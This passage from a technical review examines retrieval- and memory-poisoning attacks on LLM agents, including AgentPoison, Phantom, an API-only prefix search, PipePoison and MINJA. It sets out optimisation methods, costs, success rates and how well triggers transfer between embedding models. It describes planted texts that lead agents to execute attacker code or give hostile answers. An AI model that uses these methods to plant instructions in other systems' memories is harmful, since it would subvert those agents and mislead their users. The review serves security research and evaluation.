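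Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that AgentPoison needs the embedding model's weights, but they argue that the attacker can use a public model instead. They reason that the search finds a region that is unusual in meaning, which is probably also unusual for other models trained on similar data. A trigger built on a public model should therefore work against an agent whose model is secret. This is plausible, but none of the four losses rewards a trigger for working on a second model, so the argument needs experimental support.

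The assumption that the attacker has the weights is more realistic for some of their agents than for others. Anyone can download the embedding models behind the question-answering and health-records agents, but the researchers trained the driving agent's models on that agent's own data. That data is public because the agent is a research project, so an outsider could train a similar model. A company that makes self-driving cars would normally publish neither its data nor its weights.

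AgentPoison also requires some knowledge of the memory's contents. The attacker can't compute the uniqueness loss without the legitimate keys or a sample of similar texts. Such a sample is easy to get for an agent that searches Wikipedia, but if the agent stores a hospital's past questions, the attacker would have to guess what clinicians ask.

### Searching through an API

Chang and colleagues attack systems that retrieve documents or emails for a language model to read. Their attacker can't see the collection or the weights of the embedding and language models, and can plant only one text for each targeted request. The attacker learns about the embedding model only from the vectors it returns.

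The request contains no trigger. The attacker instead picks an ordinary question that somebody is likely to ask, such as how to claim travel expenses, and writes a text $d$ with harmful instructions. They then look for a short string of tokens $x$ to put in front of $d$, so that the whole text gets a vector close to that of the question $q$. The quantity to maximise is

$$f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,d)\big),$$

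where $\Vert$ stands for joining two texts. The system in these tests retrieves five texts, so the planted one gets in if fewer than five legitimate documents are more similar to the question. The attacker doesn't know how similar those documents are and simply tries to make $f(x)$ as high as possible.

For this search, the researchers use the cross-entropy method, which statisticians originally developed for simulating rare events. The method keeps a table of probabilities, with one entry for every token at every position in the prefix. At the start, all tokens are equally likely. The search then repeats four steps:

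1. Sample a batch of prefixes at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Score each prefix by computing $f(x)$ from the vectors.
3. Keep the best fifth of the batch.
4. Update the table so that tokens that are common among the best prefixes become more likely at the same positions.

Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the search keeps the best 1,000 prefixes from a batch of 5,000. A token starts with a probability of 1 in 30,000 at some position. If it appears there in two of the 1,000 kept prefixes, its share is 0.2%. The new probability is a weighted average of the old probability and this share. Chang and colleagues give the old probability a weight of 45% and the share 55%, so the token's probability rises to about 0.11%, more than 30 times its starting value. The token will appear much more often in the next batch, but if it did well only by luck, it will tend to drop out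 in later rounds.

The table treats each position separately, so it can't record that two tokens work well only as a pair. Chang and colleagues prove that the method quickly finds a nearly optimal prefix if each token adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the others. Real embedding models don't meet this condition exactly, but they consider it a reasonable approximation because many models combine token vectors in a way that makes token order less important.

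The default search runs for 30 rounds of 5,000 prefixes, so it makes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model for each target request. The researchers report a cost of $0.21 per request with a small model from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba. With open models on a single high-end graphics processor, the search took between 1.6 and 7.6 minutes. A simple search that tries every token once at each of ten positions would need 300,000 calls with a vocabulary of 30,000, roughly twice as many as the cross-entropy method.

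Other search methods also work with vectors alone. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters a population of passages, favouring those most similar to the average vector of a group of similar queries. A single passage can therefore work for the whole group. By contrast, the attack by Chang and colleagues needs a new search and a new planted text for every request it targets. At $0.21 per request, targeting a thousand requests would cost only $210, but the attacker would also have to plant a thousand texts.

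An attacker could use the same approach to find an AgentPoison trigger. The uniqueness and compactness losses depend only on vectors, so the attacker can compute them through an API. Scoring each candidate on 64 requests instead of one would take 64 times as many calls and cost about $13 at the lower price. The attacker would pay this once, because the same trigger works for every request. Chang and colleagues didn't try this, and the estimate excludes the language model calls needed to check that the agent takes the target action.

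An attacker with API access can also train a copy of the embedding model and compute gradients on the copy. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, sent texts to commercial embedding models and trained their own model to produce the same vectors. Their copy cost less than $300 and matched the originals' performance at search. However, such a copy may still embed an unusual string of tokens differently from the original, so the attacker would need to check any trigger on the original API.

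### How well the API attack works

Chang and colleagues tested the attack on 11 standard document collections, with 100 requests for each and one planted text per request. They used the same small open embedding model throughout. Retrieval succeeded if the planted text was among the top five results.

| Collection | 3-token prefix (%) | 5-token prefix (%) | 10-token prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
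| NFCorpus (medicine) | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 10.2 | 62.4 | 99.8 |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | 0.4 | 7.6 | 87.6 |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 1.8 | 16.6 | 77.5 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 7.9 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 28.4 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

With ten tokens, the attack succeeded on at least 97.8% of requests in eight of the collections. TREC-COVID, ArguAna and MS MARCO were harder to attack. Collection size made little difference, since FEVER has 5.4 million documents and was almost completely vulnerable. How closely the legitimate documents matched the request mattered more.

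The researchers then tried eight embedding models on one of the collections, a set of finance questions. Success was 90% on OpenAI's model and 100% on the other seven, which ranged from 110 million to 8 billion parameters and included two more commercial services. Every figure is a multiple of ten, so this test may have used as few as ten requests per model. The abstract describes near-100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models", but the researchers tested only one model on all 11 collections and compared the eight models only on the finance questions.

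In the main tests, the systems never retrieved the planted text without a prefix. Chang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main obstacle for an attacker who hides instructions in documents. This result depends on what the text was about. It was a general command to answer "Yes" to everything, which has nothing in common with a question about finance or medicine. In a separate test, the researchers planted false information on the subject of the question, and this text reached the top five without a prefix for 46% of requests on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA. An attacker therefore needs to optimise text that is unrelated to the question, but may not need to optimise anything if the aim is only to spread a false claim.

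A simpler method, which also requires no access to the embedding model, is to put the question itself in front of the harmful text. On ArguAna, this succeeded for only about 20% of requests. The researchers left out gradient-based attacks, partly because earlier work had found them about as effective as repeating the question. Their tests therefore don't directly show how much an attacker loses by having vectors but no gradients. But retrieval was already close to 100% in most collections, so gradients could add little there except speed.

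The attack also worked on agents that searched a collection of real business emails. These agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, so their wording differed from the wording the attacker had optimised the prefix for. The planted email still reached the top five results in at least 98% of cases. Agents varied widely in how often they then executed the planted code. A single agent running on GPT-4o did so in only 4% of runs, while a team of agents running on the same model did so in 72%.

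Chang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks, including AgentPoison, for assuming that the user's request contains optimised tokens. Gowda measured how much AgentPoison depends on this. At least one planted record was among the results for every test request when the trigger was included, but for only 25% of requests when it wasn't. Chang's attacker only has to predict what someone will ask, whereas an AgentPoison trigger works on requests the attacker never thought of.

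### When the attacker needs transfer

An attacker who can run or query the agent's embedding model can build and check a trigger on that model. Whether a trigger transfers from one embedding model to another matters only when the attacker can do neither. How often that happens depends on where the agent's developers get their model.

Many developers use a public embedding model, so an attacker can download the same model and its weights. Wang and colleagues point out that open embedding models perform almost as well as the best commercial ones, and that popular software for building assistants, such as Open WebUI, AnythingLLM and PrivateGPT, uses them. The attacker still needs to know which model the developer chose, but may learn this from documentation, public code or a default setting. An attacker who can narrow the choice to a few models can build a separate trigger for each.

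A commercial embedding API doesn't give developers the model's weights, but an attacker can usually open an account with the same provider and get the same vectors for a few cents. The provider could notice 150,000 nearly identical texts from one customer, though it couldn't easily tell which agent they were aimed at. Chen and colleagues treated OpenAI's older embedding model as a black box that an attacker could target only by transferring a trigger optimised on another model. The later results suggest that an attacker could have optimised a trigger on it directly.

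The attacker depends on transfer when the embedding model is private. A maker of self-driving cars might train one on its own data, for example, or a large platform might build one and not sell access to it. A private model often starts from a public one, which gives the attacker an obvious surrogate, but the extra training changes its vectors. None of these studies counted how many deployed agents use a private model. Such models are probably more common in specialised or sensitive systems, where general-purpose models perform worse and companies have more data of their own.

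In an intermediate case, the attacker can use any model on the market but doesn't know which one the agent uses. Li and colleagues note that attackers often can't know the details of the system they are attacking. A trigger that worked on many models would solve this problem, but Chang and colleagues got mixed results when they tried prefixes on models other than the ones the prefixes were built for. They suspect that an attacker needs at least a good guess at which model the agent uses.

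An attacker who has the right embedding model may still compute the wrong vectors, because the system may change text before embedding it. Some memory systems summarise a conversation and embed the summary, and some agents rewrite a request and embed the rewritten version. To reproduce the vectors, the attacker must also reproduce these steps, which depend on a language model and on instructions that the developers may keep secret.

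## Experiments on whether triggers work on other embedding models

Researchers test transfer by building an attack on one embedding model and trying it unchanged on another. Published retrieval rates for the poisoned text range from zero to about 90% of requests. Much of this spread seems to come from differences in how the attacks work, so one attack's success is weak evidence that another will transfer.

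### AgentPoison's triggers

Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on five embedding models (DPR, ANCE, BGE, REALM and ORQA) and tried each trigger on the other four. They also tried the triggers on text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial OpenAI model that they could use only as a target because it returns vectors but no gradients. They ran the tests on all three of their agents, with the same trigger lengths and numbers of planted records as in their main experiments.

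The paper reports that triggers generally transfer well, even between contrastive models and models trained jointly with a language model. Transfer was better between models in the same group. The results appear as matrices of source and target models, which show retrieval success, the target-action rate and accuracy on requests without the trigger. The discussion gives no average and doesn't define high transfer. The matrices don't show end-to-end success, so it isn't clear how often a transferred trigger led to harm.

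Retrieval success is the most informative of the three measures. The target-action rate covers only requests for which retrieval succeeded, so it mostly reflects the language model. Accuracy without the trigger shows whether the attack stays hidden on the new embedding model, but a trigger that never retrieves the poisoned entries would also leave accuracy unchanged.

The choice of models probably favoured transfer. DPR, REALM and ORQA are all based on BERT, so their original versions share an architecture and a vocabulary. They therefore split an unfamiliar phrase into the same tokens, whereas models with different vocabularies may not. REALM and ORQA also share the Inverse Cloze warm-up, which could explain the good transfer between them just as well as their joint training does.

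The driving agent may be an especially favourable test of transfer, because Chen and colleagues trained both types of embedding model on that agent's own data. They expect triggers to transfer between models trained on similar data, so identical training data is the best case. An attacker targeting a company's private model would usually have to work with different data.

OpenAI's commercial model is the most useful target in these tests because the researchers could neither train nor inspect it, much like the secret models an attacker might face. Success on it would be good evidence that triggers can transfer beyond closely related research models. However, it is only one model, and OpenAI has since released newer ones.

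### Passages built on Contriever

Chaudhari and colleagues got much worse results with Phantom, in which the trigger is an ordinary name and the attacker optimises the stored passage. They built a passage on Contriever and tried it on three other models. It reached the top five results 16% of the time on Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO search questions, and never on DPR or ANCE.

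Passages that the researchers optimised directly on Contriever-MS or DPR reached the top five for at least 38% of questions with every name they tried. The attack therefore lost most of its strength because the attacker had optimised the passages on the wrong model, not simply because the other models are hard to attack.

The result for Contriever-MS is particularly relevant to private embedding models that were trained from a public one. Here the public version was a poor substitute for the further-trained model, but one test isn't enough to tell how much further training is usually needed to make an attack fail.

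The failure on DPR also shows that a shared architecture and vocabulary aren't enough for transfer. Contriever and DPR both build on BERT, yet the passage never worked on DPR.

Zhong and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with corpus poisoning. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reproduced that attack and also found that it performed poorly on embedding models the attacker had no access to. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that transfer between retrieval models is difficult.

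Changing the document collection had no such effect. Chaudhari and colleagues built a passage with MS MARCO and tested it on another collection, Natural Questions, with the same embedding model. It ranked in the top five 100% of the time. This makes sense because the embedding model alone determines how similar a given passage and question are. A new collection changes which legitimate documents compete with the passage.

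The researchers also had some success against Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from files on a user's computer and doesn't disclose its embedding model. They built a 128-token passage using Contriever and added it to the application's default collection of texts about video games. The passage was the top result for their example questions about a games console, and the language model followed the passage's instruction to give a hostile answer.

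The researchers repeated the test with about 50,000 emails and a common financial word as the trigger. The application retrieved the passage when a question contained the word, and did not retrieve it in an example without the word. The examples show that a passage can work on an undisclosed model, but the researchers don't report a success rate. The application's model might also be similar to Contriever. In the video game test, the default collection was small, so the planted passage probably had little competition, and the planted instruction itself contained the console's name.

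### Prefixes for a particular question

Chang and colleagues tested whether triggers transfer among eight embedding models, all newer than most of the models in the AgentPoison tests. Three came from the open Qwen3 family and ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A fourth was Alibaba's commercial Qwen model. The others were GTE, the MS MARCO version of Contriever, and commercial models from OpenAI and Voyage AI.

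For each model, the researchers built short prefixes that make a harmful text resemble a chosen question. They tested the prefixes on the other models, using finance questions from the FiQA collection. An attack counted as successful if the harmful text was among the top five results.

Prefixes built on one Qwen model worked well on the rest of the family, including between the open models and the commercial one. An attacker who knows only the model family might therefore succeed. But prefixes built on the smallest Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model.

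Prefixes built on OpenAI's model did much better, with an average success rate of 74% across the target models. They succeeded more than 60% of the time on seven of the eight models, including OpenAI's own, and the exception was Contriever. If the 74% average also includes OpenAI's model, the average for the other seven was slightly lower, because the prefixes did better on OpenAI's model.

Transfer can thus work much better in one direction than in the other. Prefixes built using an OpenAI embedding model succeeded more than 60% of the time on the smallest Qwen model, at least six times the rate in the opposite direction. A single measure of similarity between two embedding models could not explain this difference. The difference also means that an attacker's best surrogate may not be an open model, even though only open models provide gradients.

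The good transfer results may not hold for other collections, since the researchers tested transfer between models only on FiQA. FiQA was one of the easier collections to attack when the attacker could use the target's embedding model. On MS MARCO, where legitimate documents match the questions more closely, even direct attacks typically needed longer prefixes, of around 15 tokens, to succeed more than 80% of the time. Transferred prefixes would probably do worse there than on FiQA.

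Like Phantom's passages, the prefixes optimised by Chang and colleagues were less affected by other changes than by a change of embedding model. The researchers took a prefix optimised for one harmful text and put it in front of randomly chosen texts. It made every text more similar to the target question, and in the best cases raised the cosine similarity from about −0.1 to 0.76. An attacker may therefore be able to reuse a prefix for different purposes against the same embedding model. The researchers acknowledge that they can't ensure transfer between models with different architectures.

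### Ordinary language tuned on several systems

PipePoison, the attack in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, uses no trigger phrase. The attacker publishes ordinary sentences on a website and hopes that an agent will read them and store them in memory. The sentences make a false claim about a subject that users are likely to ask about later, such as the budget for a family celebration.

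The attacker can't query the victim's agent, so they set up local agents with their own memories. A language model writes a candidate text, and each local agent processes it. The attacker then computes three scores from 0 to 1. The writing score $w$ measures how much of the false claim and its key terms the memory kept. The retrieval score $r$ is 1 if the resulting memory is among the top five results for a relevant question, and 0 otherwise. The attacker computes the use score $u$ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the memory.

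The attacker uses these scores to decide what to improve:

$$\ell_w=1-w,\qquad \ell_r=w(1-r),\qquad \ell_u=wr(1-u).$$

Suppose the agent stores most of the claim but doesn't retrieve it, so $w=0.9$ and $r=0$. The losses are 0.1 for writing, 0.9 for retrieval and 0 for use. Because the retrieval loss is largest, the language model revises the text to make it easier to retrieve. If the agent had stored only a small part of the claim, with $w=0.3$ and $r=0$, the losses would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the model would first revise the text so that the agent stores more of the claim. Each later loss stays small until the earlier steps succeed, so the attacker doesn't work on a step the text hasn't reached.

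To make the text work on unknown systems, the attacker tests the same text on $n$ different local systems and combines the losses for each step $j$:

$$L_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\ell_{i,j}.$$

The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for systems on which the text does badly, and $\alpha_j$ is larger for steps that cause more trouble across all the systems. A text that works very well on two systems and fails on a third therefore still needs revision. AgentPoison has no such term, since it optimises the trigger on one embedding model at a time.

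The researchers tested 300 attack tasks from three public datasets. The victim's memory held 1,000 legitimate entries, including ones with the correct answers. In the matched tests, the attacker tuned the text on a local copy of the victim's system. These tests don't measure transfer, even when repeated with different embedding models, because the attacker's local model always matches the victim's.

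For the transfer tests in the table, the researchers tuned each attack text on three local systems, which used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large with several language models. They then tried the text unchanged on other systems. An attack succeeded end to end if the agent's behaviour or answer served the attacker's goal.

| Test | Retrieval in the top five (%) | End-to-end success (%) |
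|---|---|---|
| Matched, with each of three embedding models in turn | 91–99 | 70–73 |
| Transfer test: language and embedding models used in tuning | 87–93 | 71–74 |
| Transfer test: partly different models | 86–88 | 67–71 |
| Transfer test: language and embedding models both unseen | 89–91 | 73–74 |
| Transfer test: agent software and memory system also unseen | 86–88 | 58–64 |

On the unseen embedding models in the fourth row, retrieval was about as high as on the systems used for tuning, and end-to-end success was no lower. But that row covers only two configurations, and both also had a new language model. The "partly different" tests are harder to interpret because an embedding model in a new combination may not be new to the attacker.

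Without the planted text, agents in the matched tests did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases, so ordinary errors can't explain the results. But the high retrieval rates don't necessarily show that the tuning transferred, because the planted text is about the same subject as the user's question, and any good embedding model should place the two close together.

A comparison with MINJA supports this explanation. MINJA doesn't optimise its text for an embedding model, yet the researchers' adapted version achieved average retrieval of 87.6% in the matched tests, compared with 94.2% for PipePoison. The gap in end-to-end success was larger, at 73.4% for PipePoison and 48.2% for MINJA. Retrieval seems to depend mostly on the false claim's subject, while tuning helps the claim survive the memory system and influence the agent. MINJA's stable results across six embedding models in its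 original study also fit this explanation.

Tuning too much can reduce transfer. The researchers normally stopped when the combined score reached 0.7. Raising this threshold to 0.9 improved results when the test setup matched the one used for tuning, with retrieval rising from 99% to 100% and end-to-end success from 73% to 91%. But with different agent software, a different memory system and a different combination of models, the higher threshold reduced retrieval from 96% to 68% and end-to-end success from 69% to 46%. The text had apparently become too specialised for the attacker's local systems. The embedding model in this test had been used during tuning, so its being unfamiliar can't explain the whole drop.

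PipePoison also competes with legitimate memories on the same subject. When the victim's memory grew from 100 to 3,000 entries, retrieval fell from 99% to 77% in the worst case. Its good transfer therefore involves a trade-off. PipePoison works only on questions about a chosen subject, whereas an AgentPoison trigger is meant to work on any request and to avoid competition from ordinary records.

### How a shared phrase could help a trigger transfer

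The attacks also differ in what the victim's embedding model has to match. AgentPoison puts the same phrase in the request and in the planted key. If the victim uses a single encoder for both, their vectors may be similar even if the attacker chose the phrase using a different encoder. In Phantom and the prefix attack, the question doesn't contain the optimised tokens, so those tokens have to move the stored text's vector towards the question's. They may affect the vector differently in another model.

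This difference could explain why Chen and colleagues report good transfer while Chaudhari and colleagues found almost none. This explanation is an inference from how the attacks are designed, and neither study tested it directly.

A simplified model shows how a shared phrase could work. Suppose that a text's vector is a weighted mixture of one vector for its ordinary wording and another for the phrase, with weight $\alpha$ on the phrase. Suppose also that all these vectors have length 1, and that the phrase's vector is at right angles to those for ordinary wording. If the request and the planted key have a similarity of $c$ without the phrase, adding it to both gives

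$$s_{\text{planted}}=\frac{(1-\alpha)^2c+\alpha^2}{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}.$$

A legitimate key doesn't contain the phrase. If its similarity to the original request is $c'$, its similarity to the request with the phrase is

$$s_{\text{legitimate}}=\frac{(1-\alpha)c'}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}}.$$

For example, take a planted key with an ordinary similarity of 0.6 and a much closer legitimate key with a similarity of 0.9.

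| Weight of the phrase | Similarity to the planted key | Similarity to the legitimate key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The planted key is retrieved once the phrase's weight is a little above 0.4. The direction of the phrase's vector doesn't matter, as long as it is the same in both texts and differs from ordinary wording. A second embedding model could therefore give the phrase a completely different vector and still retrieve the planted key if it gave the phrase enough weight.

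Optimisation could still help in this model by finding tokens that many embedding models weight heavily. A trigger made of such tokens would transfer better than a random phrase. The shared phrase and the unusual region proposed by Chen and colleagues could both contribute to transfer.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that repeating a trigger name in a stored passage wasn't enough to get the passage retrieved, which suggests that a shared phrase has a limited effect on retrieval. However, the rest of their passage was a command to the language model and looked nothing like a question. AgentPoison's planted keys also resemble the user's request in their ordinary wording, so the shared phrase has less of a difference to make up for.

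Chen and colleagues also changed the trigger in the request while leaving the planted keys as they were. On the driving agent, retrieval success was 80.0% with the original trigger, 78.4% after they inserted a word, 66.0% after they rephrased the trigger and 46.9% after they inserted three random letters. On the records agent, it fell from 98.9% to between 85.1% and 93.0%. Retrieval therefore doesn't require an exact match, at least on the embedding model for which the attacker built the trigger. A rephrased trigger can still share words or meaning with the original, so this result doesn't rule out the shared-phrase explanation.

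In the same test on question answering, retrieval success rose from 65.5% to between 84.9% and 92.9% with the altered triggers. Accuracy on requests without the trigger was about 15 percentage points lower than in the main experiment, although changing the trigger shouldn't affect those requests. The two experiments probably used different settings, so the increase doesn't show that altering a trigger makes it work better.

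### Why transfer tests need a random trigger

If a shared phrase can produce a match by itself, retrieval success on a second model doesn't prove that the optimisation transferred. The researchers would also need to test a random phrase of the same length in the same planted keys and requests. Chen and colleagues include a random trigger in their tests of trigger length and the number of planted records, but they don't describe one in the transfer tests, where it would be most useful.

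The main results are a rough substitute, because two of the older methods, BadChain and GCG, don't optimise their phrases for retrieval. The table shows how often these phrases made agents running on GPT-3.5 retrieve only poisoned records.

| Agent | Embedding model | BadChain (%) | GCG (%) | AgentPoison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Contrastive | 43.2 | 18.5 | 80.0 |
| Driving | Joint | 35.6 | 32.1 | 84.4 |
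| Questions | Contrastive | 49.4 | 40.2 | 65.5 |
| Questions | Joint | 2.8 | 19.5 | 64.7 |
| Records | Contrastive | 11.2 | 9.4 | 98.9 |
| Records | Joint | 21.1 | 12.5 | 97.9 |

A trigger phrase not optimised for retrieval can succeed on almost half of all requests. AgentPoison's optimisation clearly raises the success rate on the embedding model the attacker builds the trigger for, especially with the records agent. It is unclear how much of that gain remains on another embedding model.

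The baseline success rate also varies widely between embedding models. In question answering, BadChain's phrase succeeded for 49.4% of questions with DPR and 2.8% with REALM. A transferred trigger with the same success rate on both models could therefore be a large improvement over this baseline on REALM but little or no improvement on DPR.

If $a$ is the retrieval success of a transferred trigger, $b$ that of a random phrase and $c$ that of a trigger optimised directly on the target, the share of the optimisation's benefit that transfers is

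$$\frac{a-b}{c-b}.$$

Suppose a transferred trigger succeeds for 55% of questions on both models, with BadChain's figures as the baseline in place of a random phrase's. The trigger would keep (55 − 49.4) / (65.5 − 49.4), or about 35%, of the benefit on DPR, and (55 − 2.8) / (64.7 − 2.8), or about 84%, on REALM. Without the baseline, the two results would look identical.

The prefix attack has a better baseline because, in the main tests by Chang and colleagues, the systems never retrieved the harmful text without a prefix. These tests used only the GTE model, and adding random tokens might have had some effect, but the 74% average for OpenAI-built prefixes is unlikely to be mostly chance. The corresponding control for PipePoison would be an untuned text on the same subject, tested on the same unseen embedding models.

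### The results compared

The studies count success differently. AgentPoison has to fill all $K$ places with poisoned records, while the other attacks need only one planted text among the top four or five results. This makes a high AgentPoison figure harder to achieve, although $K$ must have been small in some tests. The records agent had only two planted records, which could fill all the places only if $K$ was at most two.

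PipePoison's end-to-end success rate was 34% to 39% when the agent retrieved one memory and 67% to 73% when it retrieved five. Because the number of retrieved records matters this much, the retrieval figures in the table are not a ranking of the attacks.

| What the attacker transferred | Built on | Tried on | Collection | Required result | Retrieval success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison trigger | DPR, ANCE, BGE, REALM or ORQA | The other four and OpenAI's ada-002 | Memories of three agents | All $K$ records poisoned | Described as high, and better between models with similar training |
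| Phantom passage | Contriever | Contriever-MS | MS MARCO | Top 5 | 16% |
| Phantom passage | Contriever | DPR and ANCE | MS MARCO | Top 5 | 0% |
| Phantom passage | Contriever | Undisclosed model in Chat with RTX | Video game texts and emails | Top 4 | Worked in published examples; no rate given |
| Ten-token prefix | A Qwen model | Other Qwen models | FiQA | Top 5 | Described as good |
| Ten-token prefix | Smallest Qwen model | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | FiQA | Top 5 | 10% |
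| Ten-token prefix | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | The models in the eight-model test | FiQA | Top 5 | 74% on average |
| PipePoison text | Three local systems with OpenAI embedding models | Unseen embedding and language models | 1,000 legitimate memories | Top 5 | 89–91% |
| PipePoison text | Three local systems with OpenAI embedding models | Unseen models, agent software and memory system | 1,000 legitimate memories | Top 5 | 86–88% |

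## Why a trigger may fail on another embedding model

A trigger fails on a second embedding model when that model ranks legitimate records above the planted ones. The second model may split the trigger into different tokens, lack the quirks the trigger exploits, have been trained on different data, treat word position differently, or score the legitimate records more highly. Several of these causes can act at once, and researchers have tested some much more directly than others.

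### Tokenisers

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the embedding model processes it. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits the invented phrase "quelmar drift" into "quel", "mar" and "drift", while another model's splits it into "que", "lma", "r" and "drift". The second model then starts from input vectors that the trigger search on the first model did not cover.

The 40 embedding models examined in *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) have vocabularies ranging from about 30,000 to 250,000 entries. But none of the transfer experiments changed only the tokeniser, so its effect on transfer remains a hypothesis.

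Differences between tokenisers can't be the whole explanation. Phantom's passage, built using Contriever, failed on DPR even though the two models share a vocabulary. Prefixes built on OpenAI's model usually worked on the smallest Qwen model, but prefixes built on that Qwen model rarely worked on OpenAI's. Tokeniser differences don't easily explain this asymmetry, since the same two tokenisers are involved in both directions.

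An attacker can try to make a string work on several models by optimising it on all of them at once, but a token-by-token gradient search is hard to run on models with different vocabularies because they divide the text differently. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) searched for jailbreak strings, which are meant to make a language model ignore its safety training. They could not combine some of their models in one search because the tokenisers didn't match.

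### Quirks of a single model

The search accepts any token that lowers the loss, even if the effect has nothing to do with the token's meaning. A trigger may therefore exploit a quirk that other embedding models don't share.

Embedding models certainly have such peculiarities. *Sticking to the Mean* describes "sticky tokens", which pull the similarity of two sentences towards a fixed value $u$ when someone inserts them repeatedly into one of the sentences. The value $u$ is the average similarity between the model's own token vectors, about 0.8 for one small model. A token $t$ counts as sticky if

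$$\lvert\cos(s_1,\,s_2\text{ with }t\text{ inserted }n\text{ times})-u\rvert\le\epsilon$$

for the sentence pairs tested, whatever the sentences mean. The researchers used $n=8$ and set the tolerance $\epsilon$ separately for each model.

They found 868 sticky tokens in the 40 models, between 2 and 103 per model. Many were markers with a technical function, unused vocabulary entries or fragments of foreign words, which suggests the models had seen too little of them in training. The kinds of sticky token varied widely between model families, but models from the same family often had some in common. For example, one unused entry was sticky in 8 of the 11 models built on the language model T5.

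Sticky tokens can greatly reduce one model's search performance and barely affect another's. On a medical search test, inserting them cut a small T5-based model's score from 28.6 to 13.7, while ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. The E5 model's own sticky tokens lowered its score only from 37.1 to 37.0. The researchers did not test one model's sticky tokens on another. They also looked for tokens that pull similarity towards an average, whereas an attacker wants high similarity to particular records. The study shows that embedding models have quirks that differ between families, but it does not show that optimised triggers depend on those quirks.

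Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, optimised 50-token documents to attack each of eight embedding models, then tested them unchanged on the others. The documents were jumbles of word fragments, often from several languages. For every pair of models, the transferred documents reached the top 20 for fewer than 1% of queries.

Contriever was very easy to attack directly, as documents optimised on it reached the top 20 for 89% to 99.5% of queries. Documents optimised on other models evidently failed against it because they exploited weaknesses that Contriever does not share. Li and colleagues link Contriever's vulnerability to its use of dot products, which favour long vectors. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so optimising a document for it on another model does not steer the search towards long vectors.

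Li and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, training and geometry caused the failures, but they did not test these causes separately.

*Confundo* (2026) gives more indirect evidence of quirks. The attacker fine-tunes a system that generates poisoned texts, using feedback from one or more embedding models. Fine-tuning with one embedding model mainly helped against victims that used the same model, while fine-tuning with three together also helped against other models. This would be expected if single-model optimisation exploits quirks, because a text that relies on one model's quirk will do badly on the other two.

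### Training data and objectives

Two models with the same architecture and tokeniser can still embed a string differently if they were trained on different data. Phantom's passage transferred poorly from Contriever to Contriever-MS, which is the closest thing to a controlled test, since the two models differ only in their training.

Even this test doesn't isolate how the passage's own vector changed. The questions and documents came from MS MARCO, the collection used for the further training, so Contriever-MS had probably learned to give the right documents for these questions higher scores. That would also have lowered the planted passage's rank.

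Training also seems to affect which words a model responds to. When Chaudhari and colleagues optimised passages directly on each model, a basketball player's name was the hardest of three triggers on DPR and the easiest on Contriever-MS. The names of a games console and a streaming service were harder on Contriever-MS than on DPR. A trigger that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on another. However, the passages for DPR were twice as long, so not all of the difference comes from the models.

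The evidence that training objectives affect transfer is weaker. AgentPoison's triggers transferred better between models with similar objectives, but those models also had other things in common.

### Word position

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of position directly. They optimised short prefixes for the start of a harmful text, then moved them further into the text without changing any tokens. On OpenAI's model, retrieval fell from 80% at the start to almost zero at position 20. On most of the other models, retrieval changed fairly little and stayed above 50% wherever the prefix was.

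The researchers also scattered the prefix's tokens at random through the harmful text. Retrieval stayed above 90% on GTE and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and above 80% on three other models, but fell to 6% on OpenAI's model. They infer that OpenAI's model encodes position more explicitly than the others, though outsiders can't inspect the model to confirm this. Position sensitivity doesn't protect the model, because a prefix optimised from the outset for the end of the text still succeeded 60% of the time.

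These tests changed the position on one model at a time, so they don't show how much position contributes to failures between models. Sensitivity to position could help explain why transfer between OpenAI's model and the Qwen models was so lopsided. A search on a model that mostly ignores order has little reason to put the tokens in any particular order, so the resulting prefix might have a quite different effect on OpenAI's model. A prefix built on OpenAI's model has both suitable tokens and a suitable order, and only the tokens matter on a model that ignores order. Researchers could check this by shuffling the tokens in the OpenAI-built prefixes before trying them on the Qwen models. If the explanation is right, the shuffled prefixes should work nearly as well on those models as the originals.

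Position may matter less for AgentPoison because the trigger is in both the request and the planted key. If it is at the end of both, a position-sensitive model should treat the two copies alike. But if a user pastes an email containing the trigger into a request, the trigger could end up somewhere else, and the copies might then match less well.

### Competition from legitimate records

A retriever returns only the records most similar to a request, so a planted record can be very similar and still not be retrieved if enough legitimate records are more similar. Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best legitimate document, a score that a planted text has to exceed.

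On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the fifth-best document had an average similarity of about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for questions where it failed. The attack therefore tends to fail when legitimate documents already match the question closely. Document length made no clear difference.

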